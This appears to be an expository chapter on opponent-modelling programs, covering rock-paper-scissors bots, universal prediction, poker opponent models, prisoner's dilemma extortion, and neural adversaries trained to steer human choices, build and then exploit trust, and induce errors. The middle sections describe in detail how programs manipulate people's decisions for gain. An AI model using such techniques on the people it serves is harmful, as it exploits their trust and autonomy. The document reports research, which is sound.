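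Dan Egnor wrote Iocaine Powder for the first International RoShamBo Programming Competition in 1999 (RoShamBo is another name for rock-paper-scissors). The program allows for the possibility that an opponent has anticipated its predictions. Bozsolik explains the reasoning in *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*. Suppose the program predicts that the opponent will throw rock. The direct reply is paper, but an opponent who foresees paper will throw scissors, which rock beats. An opponent who foresees rock will throw paper, which scissors beats. One more step leads back to paper, so each prediction yields only three possible replies.

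The opponent may be using the same predictor against Iocaine Powder, so the program runs the predictor a second time with the players' positions exchanged, to find out what such an opponent would expect it to play. The table shows all six strategies for a case in which both runs predict rock.

| Predicted throw | What the program assumes about the opponent | Program plays |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's: rock | Throws rock as predicted | Paper |
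| Opponent's: rock | Expects paper and throws scissors | Rock |
| Opponent's: rock | Expects rock and throws paper | Scissors |
| Program's own: rock | Expects rock and throws paper | Scissors |
| Program's own: rock | Expects scissors and throws rock | Paper |
| Program's own: rock | Expects paper and throws scissors | Rock |

The six strategies always recommend each throw exactly twice, so their recommendations alone give no reason to prefer one throw. The program therefore follows the strategy that has won most often. If the opponent has consistently reasoned one step beyond the direct reply, this will be the strategy designed for that level of reasoning. The method works as long as the opponent stays at the same level for a while.

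Iocaine Powder applies the six strategies to several predictors. One predicts the opponent's most common throw, and others search the match for earlier stretches that resemble the latest rounds. The program compares the strategies' records over different periods, such as the last 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds, and uses the period that has worked best. It also keeps a score for random guessing, and switches to it if a stronger opponent drives every other strategy's score below that, which limits further losses.

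Darse Billings, who organised the 1999 competition and a second one in 2000, had the programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. He warned entrants that the field would include some deliberately weak programs. This was meant to reward prediction, and the random entry finished in the middle of the rankings, according to Bozsolik. The International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo* lists Iocaine Powder as the 1999 winner. It came third in 2000, behind Greenberg and Meminator. Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, extended Egnor's method with better ways of matching past play.

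In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues used 43 of the competition programs to test newer learning methods. A program's overall score is its average lead over 1,000 rounds against an opponent drawn at random from the 43, minus the most that any of the 43 wins from it. The subtracted amount estimates the program's exploitability.

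| Program | Average lead | Largest average loss to any of the 43 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL (trained on the 43) | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Phasenbott (a 1999 entry) | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Uniform random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

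Phasenbott shows why both measures matter. It is nearly as good as Iocaine Powder at beating the field, but at least one program in the field beats it by more than 100 points a match. Bozsolik expected that a program written specifically to beat Iocaine Powder would succeed, because Iocaine Powder does nothing to disguise its play. None of the 43 programs, including Greenberg, beats it by more than 5 points in 1,000 rounds, but they are a limited set of attackers, and a new program could do better. Training new programs to attack each of the 43 revealed an average weakness of 420 points, compared with 316 when only the existing programs were used. The 9.3 for uniform play is measurement noise, as its true exploitability is zero.

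PopRL is a neural network that the researchers trained by trial and error against the same 43 programs and a copy of itself. Its average lead was slightly larger than Iocaine Powder's, but it was easier to exploit. A related network earned about 220 points a match when it had trained on every program, but only 120 to 130 against programs it had not trained on. The researchers did not train the language model, Chinchilla, for the game. They gave it the history of the match, asked it to predict the opponent's next throw and played whatever beat that prediction. Its smallest version scored −212.9 and its largest 155.2, and language models have improved greatly since then.

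These scores are a poor guide to how the programs would do against people. A program that always throws rock loses 1,000 points to any opponent that detects the pattern, which adds about 23 points to that opponent's average over 43 opponents. Few people are that easy to beat, and the leads in Wang and colleagues' experiment were much smaller relative to the number of rounds played.

### What universal prediction guarantees

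All these programs rely on guesses about which patterns an opponent might follow. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) proved that a predictor can do well without such a guess. Its universal predictor works on any endless sequence of two symbols, such as heads and tails, however it was produced. The predictor uses only past symbols, yet in the long run its share of mistakes is no higher than that of the best limited-memory predictor that could be chosen after seeing the whole sequence.

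The simplest version is measured only against the better of two fixed guesses, "always heads" and "always tails". Predicting whichever side has come up more often so far, and tossing a coin when the counts are level, can do worse than either. On the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on, this method is wrong half the time when the counts are level and every time when they are not. It therefore makes mistakes in 75% of rounds, while either fixed guess makes them in only 50%. Feder and colleagues' method avoids this by choosing at random whenever the counts are close, with probabilities that move gradually towards certainty as one side's lead grows. They note that no predictor can give a guarantee for every sequence without some randomness.

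On average, the universal method makes at most √(*n* + 1) + ½ more mistakes in *n* rounds than the better fixed guess. That is about 18 extra mistakes in 300 rounds and about 100 in 10,000. Against a player who shows heads in exactly 60% of rounds, always guessing heads gains 60 points in 300 rounds of matching pennies. The method gains an average of at least 24, because each extra mistake turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, it gains an average of at least about 1,800 points, compared with 2,000 for always guessing heads.

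To exploit patterns that depend on earlier rounds, the program can run a separate copy of the method for each context, but each copy has to learn from scratch. With the last three choices as context, there are eight copies, and the limit on extra mistakes in 300 rounds rises from about 18 to about 54. Feder and colleagues also proved that Markov predictors with long enough contexts come arbitrarily close to the best predictor with any limited memory. A program can therefore start with short contexts and lengthen them during the match. Feder and colleagues showed that the Lempel-Ziv method, which many file-compression programs use, can do this efficiently.

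Bhatt's *Universal Prediction of m−ary Sequences* extends the method to more than two symbols, as rock-paper-scissors requires. Over *n* rounds, the extended method makes at most 2√*n* more mistakes than the best fixed guess, or about 35 more in 300 rounds, however many symbols there are. Mistakes are a less exact measure of profit in rock-paper-scissors, because a wrong prediction can lead to either a tie or a loss.

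A few hundred rounds is a short match for these guarantees, especially if people change their habits every few rounds, as Arai and colleagues concluded. The guarantees hold even if the opponent adapts, as long as the program's random choice in each round stays hidden until both players have moved. But they only compare the program's results with how other predictions would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. Different predictions would have won and lost different rounds, and a person who reacts to wins and losses might then have made different moves.

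## Programs that exploit how people learn

A program can also plan for how its moves change a person's behaviour. A program that only predicts the next move picks the reply with the best expected score in that round, but a move that loses points now can create a habit that the program can exploit later. Suppose a matching pennies program deliberately lets a player win three rounds with heads. If the player then shows heads 80% of the time for ten rounds, the program loses 3 points and wins back an average of 6. To find plans like this, a program needs a model of how people learn as well as a forecast of their next move.

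### Training a program to steer choices

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched an academic competition to test this kind of influence. A person makes 100 choices between two options and earns a cent for each reward found. Before each choice, a program decides whether each option holds a reward, and the person sees the result only for the option they pick. The program tries to make the person pick one option, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each option over the 100 rounds, so it can't simply reward the target and never the other option.

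The rule has a loophole because a reward on the option the person doesn't choose still counts towards the 25, even though the person never learns of it. A program that can tell when someone is about to choose the target can use up the other option's rewards in those rounds.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used two stages to train a program that exploits how people learn. They first fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of 484 people who had done the task under other reward schedules. After each round, this "learner model" takes in the latest choice and its result, updates an internal state that summarizes the rounds so far, and gives the probability that the person will choose each option next. Training raised the probabilities it gave to the choices people had made.

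The researchers then trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a score. The adversary placed the rewards, the learner model stood in for the person, and the adversary scored a point each time the learner model chose the target. Using the learner model allowed the adversary to train for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would be impractical with real people.

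When the adversary faced new people, the learner model tracked their choices instead of making its own. Its internal state summarised what each person had experienced so far, and the adversary used that summary to place the next rewards. The networks did not change during the match, so the program tailored its play to each person using a general model of people.

The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. In simulations, the learner model chose it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of participants may have contributed to the gap. The adversary may also have led people into sequences of wins and losses that were rare in the original data, where the model's predictions are less reliable. The researchers kept the model small to limit this problem.

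In one simulated match, the adversary first rewarded the target continuously. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other option's rewards where the person would not see them and rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later. If the person chose the other option, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated person tended to try the other option, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other option just after the person had left it.

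These tactics depend on how the learner learns. The researchers trained a separate adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each option's value and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result. They then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows how often each simulated opponent chose the target.

| Adversary trained against | Model of Q-learning | Model of people |
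|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People's choices | 55.2% | 76.4% |

An adversary with the wrong theory of learning lost most of its influence, though it still did better than 50%. The right theory can also be found without fitting a network. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a competition entry they wrote by hand, on the assumption that people are drawn to regular patterns. The program first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the gaps again. Trying the other option interrupted the pattern, which resumed only when the person returned to the target. The program mostly placed the other option's rewards in rounds when the target also had one, or left them until the end.

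Two nearly identical versions of this program beat every other entry in the competition, leading 262 people to choose the target an average of 69.8% of the time, almost the same as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) nevertheless concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task, and AlphaGalileo's press release *Beyond intuition* credits the most effective schedule to a psychological model called CATIE. That conclusion probably applies to the part of the competition in which entrants fixed all the rewards in advance. The handwritten program reacted to each person's choices, and each version beat the best fixed schedule by roughly five percentage points.

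People who faced the handwritten program averaged just over 25 rewards, about what they would have earned by choosing at random. Tossing a coin earns an average of 25 whatever the program does, and always choosing the same option earns exactly 25. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that people who divided their choices fairly evenly, with 40% to 60% on the target, averaged 28, compared with 24.6 for the others. The first group kept exploring and so found rewards that the program was designed to hide.

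### Causing errors and building trust

Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same method to a test of response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. People had to press the space bar when they saw a "go" symbol, which appeared in 90% of 350 rounds, and do nothing when they saw a "no-go" symbol. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. The researchers fitted the learner model to data from 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others.

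The new participants made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This adversary received no information about the individual participant, so it exploited a weakness that people tend to share. People made more no-go errors later in the task, and the adversary moved more no-go symbols towards the end. It still spread them out, because bunching them would have helped people stay alert. Two extra errors in 350 rounds is a small effect, and rearranging the symbols gave the adversary much less control than it had over the rewards.

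The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any number of them to a trustee, played by the program. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. An investor can guarantee 20 units a round by sending nothing, but sending units increases the total the two players can share.

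Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to data from 232 people whose trustee had repaid random proportions. These people tended to invest more after a larger repayment. To earn as much as possible, a trustee therefore has to spend money on building trust, then stop repaying while there is still time to profit. An adversary trained to maximize its earnings played 209 people. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than the random trustee.

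The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning about a third leaves both with about 20. But if the investor sends fewer than 5, the trustee ends the round with less than the investor even if it repays nothing. Like the first adversary, this one therefore made large early repayments to encourage investment. It later repaid in proportion to what it received. The gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with either of the other trustees.

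### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

A program can also profit from people's learning without any data about them. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies, which they called extortionate, that tie the two players' long-run payoffs together. They used the standard payoffs: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. If *s*_X is the program's average payoff, *s*_Y is the person's and *P* is the payoff when both defect, the strategy enforces

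*s*_X − *P* = *k*(*s*_Y − *P*), with *k* > 1.

When *k* is 3, for example, the program's surplus is three times the person's. A player's surplus is their payoff minus the 1 point that both would get by always defecting. The program needs to remember only the last round, and it cooperates with a set probability after each of the four possible results. The table gives the probabilities in Press and Dyson's example.

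| Last round | Payoffs (program, person) | Chance that the program cooperates next | Change in its cooperation | Program's surplus minus 3 × person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the program cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the person cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows the change from the program's last move to its chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The program's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so these changes must average zero over a long match. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so that column must average zero too. The program's average surplus is therefore three times the person's, however the person plays.

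The person can still choose how large both surpluses are. These are the long-run averages for three simple ways of playing against the program:

| How often the person cooperates | Program earns | Person earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A person who tries different approaches and keeps whatever raises their score will learn to cooperate more, and each improvement gives the program three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated a player that repeatedly made small changes to raise its payoff against a program with *k* = 5. In every run, the player ended up cooperating fully, which earned the program 3.94 a round and the player 1.59. Both would earn 3 if they always cooperated, so the program gains by taking part of the player's share. Press and Dyson did not prove that the player always ends up cooperating fully,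 but they did prove that remembering more of the match gives it no advantage.

The program relies on the person adapting and needs no model of the individual. Someone who recognises the strategy can instead keep defecting to try to get better terms. Compared with full cooperation, constant defection lowers the person's payoff by 0.91 a round and the program's by 2.73. That may lead an opponent who can change strategy to offer better terms, but it gains nothing against a program whose strategy is fixed.

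### How people responded to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them whether their opponent was human. They used the standard payoffs, at 10 euro cents a point. Two of the four programs were extortionate, with *k* = 3 and *k* = 1.5. The other two were generous, so when the players fell short of full cooperation, the program lost more than the student.

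The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did.

| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion (*k* = 3) | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion (*k* = 1.5) | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

The strongly extortionate program would have earned about €0.37 a round if its opponents had always cooperated, nearly twice what it got. Its opponents earned about €0.13 a round, while those who faced the strongly generous program earned about €0.28.

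The difference arose because people cooperated 34.2% of the time against the extortionate programs and 67.7% of the time against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity. Hilbe and colleagues describe this refusal as costly punishment. Against strong extortion, a person who cooperated 10% less lost €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029, close to the three-to-one ratio that the strategy enforces.

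Some people who defected may not have been trying to punish the program. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Copying the program's last move would produce much of this pattern, and people who did so would defect more against the extortionate programs because those programs defected more. But more than half the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

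Sixty rounds may also have been too few for players to learn that cooperating earned them more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, using the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. They told half the students that their opponent was a computer program and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Half of each group played 60 rounds and half played at least 500.

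Extortion earned more than generosity only when people played the longer match and knew that they faced a computer. In that case, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263. The payoff relation that each program enforces implies that the students in these matches earned about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.127 points, more than mutual cooperation would have earned. When people played the longer match without knowing that they faced a computer, their cooperation with the extortionate program declined.

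Knowing their opponent was a program made these people easier to exploit. They may have seen less point in punishing a machine, or cared less about whether it treated them fairly. Both explanations fit Press and Dyson's argument that resisting makes sense only against an opponent who might give in.

People also try extortion on each other, with mixed results. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that it succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, it made cooperation break down. Extortion works better when the extorter has power over the other player. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners, and those who used extortion earned an average of 27.1 cents, while those who did not earned 22.1.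 In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion was profitable only after the experimenters added a €10 bonus for competitive success.

### A model fitted to each player

In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program gains more by fitting a model to each individual. Participants played the attacker in 50 rounds of a security game, choosing among four attacks while the program chose among four defences. Each attack succeeded 10 or 15% of the time against the best defence for it, and between 45 and 90% of the time against the other three. Participants earned five cents for each successful attack.

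The program's cognitive model kept an estimate of how much the person valued each attack. After each round, it updated the value *U* of the attack that the person had just used:

new *U* = *U* + *α*(*R* − *U*).

*R* is the result, and *α* is the learning rate, which controls how strongly the latest result counts. If success counts as 1, failure as 0 and *α* is 0.2, the value of an attack falls from 0.50 to 0.40 when it fails. The model always updated its values using the attacks the person had chosen, even when it had predicted others. One version used a preset learning rate, while the other tried a range of rates during the match and kept the one that best fit that person's choices.

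The researchers assigned 40 people to play against each version of the model, 40 to play against a program with a fixed strategy, and 40 to play against one that used the mixed strategy recommended by game theory. Random guessing would pick the best defence 25% of the time. The mixed strategy did about that well, and the fixed one did worse. The version with the preset learning rate beat guessing by about 7 percentage points and the individually fitted version by about 5, so estimating each person's learning rate brought no visible benefit. If the wrong choices were spread evenly over the other defences, these gains would prevent only about three successful attacks in every hundred.

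Veksler and colleagues suspected that people had noticed the predictions and adapted. In their second experiment, the program played a fixed or mixed strategy for 30 rounds before switching to the fitted model. The table shows how many of the 40 people in each group the model could predict in the last 20 rounds. The bottom row gives the approximate numbers expected if all 40 chose at random.

| Program's play in the first 30 rounds | Predicted at least 40% of the time | Predicted 15–35% | Predicted 10% or less |
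|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Mixed strategy | 25 | 14 | 1 |
| Fixed strategy | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Expected from random choices | 4 | 32 | 4 |

People were much easier to predict when the program had hidden its ability. The fixed strategy probably worked best because it let people form a habit. For example, if the defender always uses the first defence, the fourth attack succeeds 90% of the time, so an attacker who discovers this has good reason to keep using that attack. The program can then switch to the defence that stops it. But the program has to lose many of the first 30 rounds to set this up, so the method suits situations where the later rounds matter more.

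The evidence that some people outwitted the model is weaker. The researchers point to five people whose choices it predicted correctly 10% of the time or less, including one it got wrong 20 times in a row. They suggest that these people had worked out the prediction and done the opposite. The model would get a random player wrong 20 times in a row only about three times in a thousand, but among 40 random players, the chance of this happening at least once is about 12%. For about four of the 40, the model would be right 10% of the time or less by luck.

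### General models of human choice

These programs each used a model built for one task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a single model meant to predict human choices in any experiment that can be described in words. Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

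Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured prediction error as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and cognitive models designed for the individual tasks averaged 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

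Centaur also predicted choices in tasks missing from its training data. On a three-option choice task, a kind it had not seen, it scored 0.42, while a cognitive model scored 0.98 (lower is better). In another test, Centaur predicted moves in economic games made either by people or by an artificial agent with matching overall statistics. It was right 64% of the time for people and 35% for the agent, so it had learned something more specific to people than how often they make each move.

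Critics dispute whether this makes Centaur a model of human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and that the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. The test with the artificial agent does not answer this objection, because nobody had trained Centaur to predict the agent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same outputs by different processes, so matching people's choices does not show that a model works as they do. Binz and colleagues in places claim only that a model that predicts behaviour across many tasks is a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

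A program that only needs the next move can use any model that predicts it accurately. Steering requires more of the model, because the program deliberately creates situations that are rare in ordinary data and relies on the model being right about them. Centaur's success on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging, but those tests used data from ordinary experiments. An adversary trained against Centaur would search for whatever makes the simulated person choose the target, including quirks that real people do not share. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their much smaller model in this way. Simulated players chose the target 76.4% of the time and real people 70%, which gives some idea of how much influence can be lost.

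## Modelling an opponent in poker

A program has much less to learn from in poker than in rock-paper-scissors, where players face the same choice every round and both throws are revealed, giving the program one clear example each time. In Texas hold'em, a player's decision depends on two private cards, the public cards and all the betting so far. The limit version, which has fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁸ possible states, so a program that plays someone for a few hundred hands will almost never see the same state twice.

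When a player folds, the cards stay hidden, so nobody else can tell whether the player gave up a hopeless hand, a strong hand that would have lost, or the winning hand, as Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games*. They add that a program should learn within about 100 hands, because people do not play many thousands. They also note that strong players change their style during a session.

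### How much evidence a bluff needs

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the program bets 100 with a worthless hand. If the opponent folds, the program wins 100, and if the opponent calls, it loses 100. Against an opponent who folds with probability *f*, the bluff earns an average of

100*f* − 100(1 − *f*) = 200*f* − 100.

Bluffing is therefore profitable if the opponent folds more than half the time. It earns an average of 20 chips per attempt if the opponent folds 60% of the time, and loses an average of 20 if the opponent folds 40% of the time.

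The program has to estimate *f* from the times it has seen this opponent face such a bet. When the true rate is near a half, the standard error of the observed rate after *n* observations is about 0.5/√*n*. After 100 observations that is 5 percentage points, so 60 folds in 100 are two standard errors above 50%. After ten observations the standard error is 16 points, and a player whose true rate is 50% has about a 38% chance of folding at least six times.

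Even 100 observations are rather few. An opponent whose true folding rate is 60% will fold fewer than 60 times in nearly half of samples that size. The program needs about 190 observations to detect such an opponent four times out of five. If the situation comes up once every 50 hands, 100 observations take 5,000 hands and 190 take 9,500.

The program can start bluffing sooner than that, because a bluff breaks even on average against someone who folds exactly half the time. But bluffing loses money against someone who folds less often, and a short record may not reveal such an opponent. Someone who folds 40% of the time has about a 17% chance of folding at least six of the first ten times. How soon the program should start bluffing depends on which kinds of opponent it is likely to face.

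Folding too much is also one of the easier habits to measure, because the program sees every fold. To learn how often an opponent bluffs, the program has to call and look at the cards, and it loses chips when the opponent has a good hand.

### Counting actions

The University of Alberta's early programs dealt with the shortage of examples by grouping many situations together. *Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) describes Loki, which played limit hold'em at a full table. Loki sorted each opponent's actions by betting round and by whether continuing cost nothing, one bet or more than one. It counted how often the player folded, called or raised in each of these 12 situations. Loki blended its counts with default values until it had 20 examples of a situation (Papp, 1998). With 20 examples, a frequency near one half still has a standard error of about 11 percentage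 points.

Loki used the frequencies to estimate which cards an opponent held. After the first three public cards, an opponent could hold any of 1,081 two-card hands, and Loki gave each one a weight. If a player who rarely bet did so, Loki sharply reduced the weight of weak hands. In one example, the public cards are a three, a four and a jack. A queen and ten of spades is a good starting hand, with a weight of 0.90, but it gains little from those cards. When the opponent bets, its weight drops to 0.01.

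In a simulation with $2 and $4 bets, one copy of the poker program Loki with opponent modelling played nine copies of a basic version. After 100,000 hands, the copy with modelling was about $5,000 ahead, or five cents a hand. Loki also won consistently against people playing online for no money, but so did earlier versions without the new modelling, and the results varied too much through luck to show which was better.

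Vexbot, the program in the 2006 paper, played two-player limit hold'em and kept much more detailed records. For each sequence of bets, it counted what the opponent did next and recorded how strong a hand the opponent showed at the end. It then compared the average results of folding, calling and raising. Suppose Vexbot has put four bets into the pot and must add two more to call, which would bring the pot to 12. In its records, the opponent has bluffed 20% of the time after this betting. If Vexbot's hand beats only a bluff, calling gives an average result of 0.20 × 12 − 6 = −3.6 bets, compared with −4 for folding, so Vexbot calls.

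A limit hand can reach the showdown through 6,561 different betting sequences, so most sequences are rare. Vexbot therefore combined data on the exact sequence with data on broader groups of sequences, the broadest of which were grouped only by total number of raises. In one example, five observations of the exact sequence get 23% of the weight, a broader group with 20 observations gets about half, and a still broader one with 75 gets most of the rest.

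Vexbot also gave old observations less weight in case the opponent had changed style. If each new observation reduces the weight of the earlier ones by 5%, the latest 20 make up nearly two thirds of the total weight. However long the match, an estimate of how often the opponent takes some action is then no more precise than a plain count of about 39 observations. Its standard error is about 8 percentage points, which is too large to reliably tell a frequency of 60% from one of 50%.

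In limit hold'em the smaller bet equals the big blind, so results convert directly to mbb/game. Vexbot beat Sparbot, a program with a fixed strategy that approximated an equilibrium, by 52 mbb/game, but it typically needed several thousand hands to find the weaknesses. It also played four people:

| Opponent | Hands | Vexbot's result (mbb/game) | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,739 | −22 | 100 |
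| Intermediate | 1,507 | +136 | 150 |
| Intermediate | 821 | +440 | 210 |
| Intermediate | 773 | +371 | 220 |

The standard errors are rough estimates scaled from the program's longer matches against other programs. Only one of the four results is at least two standard errors from zero. Taken together, the three intermediate players lost about 275 mbb/game, roughly two and a half standard errors. Vexbot's win rate also rose after the first 200 to 400 hands, as expected if the program was learning. But Billings and colleagues call the matches anecdotal, which seems fair given that only four people played.

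### Weighing possible strategies

A Bayesian model starts from a range of complete strategies that an opponent might use and gives each a probability. After every hand, it raises the probability of strategies that made the opponent's actions likely and lowers the others. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, worked out how to do this for poker. If *β* is a possible strategy and *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on are the hands so far, then

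*P*(*β* | hands) ∝ *P*(*β*) × *P*(*H*₁ | *β*) × *P*(*H*₂ | *β*) × …

*P*(*β*) is the prior, the probability that the program assigns to strategy *β* before the match. If a hand ends with the cards shown, *P*(*H* | *β*) depends on how likely *β* was to act as the opponent did with those cards. If someone folds, the program adds up the probabilities for every set of cards the opponent could have held.

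A poker program gets some evidence about its opponent from a hand it folds, but much less than from calling and seeing a weak hand. For example, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be a cautious player or a bluffer. Both have a strong hand half the time and always bet it, but the cautious player also bets 10% of weak hands, while the bluffer bets 60% of them. Overall, the cautious player bets 55% of the time and the bluffer 80%. If the opponent bets and the program folds, the probability that the opponent is the bluffer rises from 50% to 59%. If the program calls and sees a weak hand, the probability rises to 86%.

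Southey and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a small game they invented. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one card and bets, then one public card appears and they bet again. Over matches of 200 hands, the Bayesian programs won more than either an equilibrium strategy or a version of Vexbot. However, the researchers drew the opponents at random from the programs' own prior, which they acknowledge is the best possible case for the programs.

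Their tests also showed a problem with programs that rely on counts alone. After a few unlucky hands, Vexbot could estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand in some situation. It would then fold there nearly every time, so it would rarely observe the cards that could correct the estimate. A prior helps because it leaves some probability on other explanations.

In full Texas hold'em, learning about each situation separately would be useless because the same one would hardly ever recur. The researchers therefore had an expert describe a player with a few settings, such as how often they bluff or fold compared with equilibrium play. Ten numbers, five for the opponent's habits and five for the opponent's beliefs about the program, determined a complete strategy. With this kind of prior, one exposed bluff changes the program's predictions throughout the game. But after 200 hands the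 Bayesian program did only slightly better than Vexbot, again against opponents drawn from its own prior. It also assumed that opponents never change strategy, which Southey and colleagues call unrealistic.

### Adjusting an equilibrium strategy

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the expert's description with an approximate equilibrium strategy computed in advance. Their program assumes that an opponent plays this strategy until the evidence suggests otherwise. It estimates how often the opponent takes an action in a given situation as

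(5 × equilibrium frequency + times seen) / (5 + all actions seen there).

Suppose the equilibrium strategy raises 50% of the time and counts as five observations, and the opponent has raised three times in ten. The opponent's estimated raise frequency is then (2.5 + 3)/15, or 37%. After 30 raises in 100 it would be 31%, and with no observations of the opponent it would stay at 50%.

The program still has to guess which hands the opponent raises with. It starts with the hands that the equilibrium strategy would raise and removes the weakest until the total matches its estimate of how often the opponent raises. This guess is cautious because it assumes the opponent chooses sensibly.

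For the first 1,000 hands of a 3,000-hand match, the program played an approximate equilibrium and counted the opponent's actions. It then played a best response to its model of the opponent, updating the model every 50 hands. The table compares it with a program that played the equilibrium strategy throughout.

| Opponent | Equilibrium (mbb/game) | With opponent model (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 646 | 719 |
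| Always calls | 582 | 930 |
| Always raises | 791 | 1,391 |
| Acts at random | 854 | 1,769 |
| GUS2 | 636 | 807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 665 | 1,156 |
| Tommybot | 552 | 1,054 |

The last three entered computer poker competitions in 2008 and 2009. The researchers chose them because they had done worst, and expected modelling to help most against weak players. The right-hand column also includes the first 1,000 hands, so it understates the program's winnings once the model was in use. Over the last 2,000 hands, the program must have won about 1,300 mbb/game against Tommybot and about 750 against the player who always folds, which is the most anyone can win from such a player.

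The equilibrium assumption can also cause mistakes. Six hands after the switch, in a match against the player who always raises, the program reached the last round of betting with a very poor hand. Its model predicted that the opponent often had weak cards too. But it had little data on how this opponent responded to a series of raises at that stage, because equilibrium play rarely leads there. It therefore used its starting assumption that an opponent with weak cards would fold, and kept bluffing against a player who never folds. In this match and the one against GUS2, the win rate fell for several hundred hands before it recovered.

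Progress since then has been slow, according to one of the two researchers. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) describes the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited" to date.

### Neural networks that read the match history

Two programs from 2026 learn how to adapt instead of following a formula. Both use transformers, neural networks that process a sequence and learn which earlier parts matter for the current decision. They adapt because their input includes the record of the match, though the networks themselves do not change during play.

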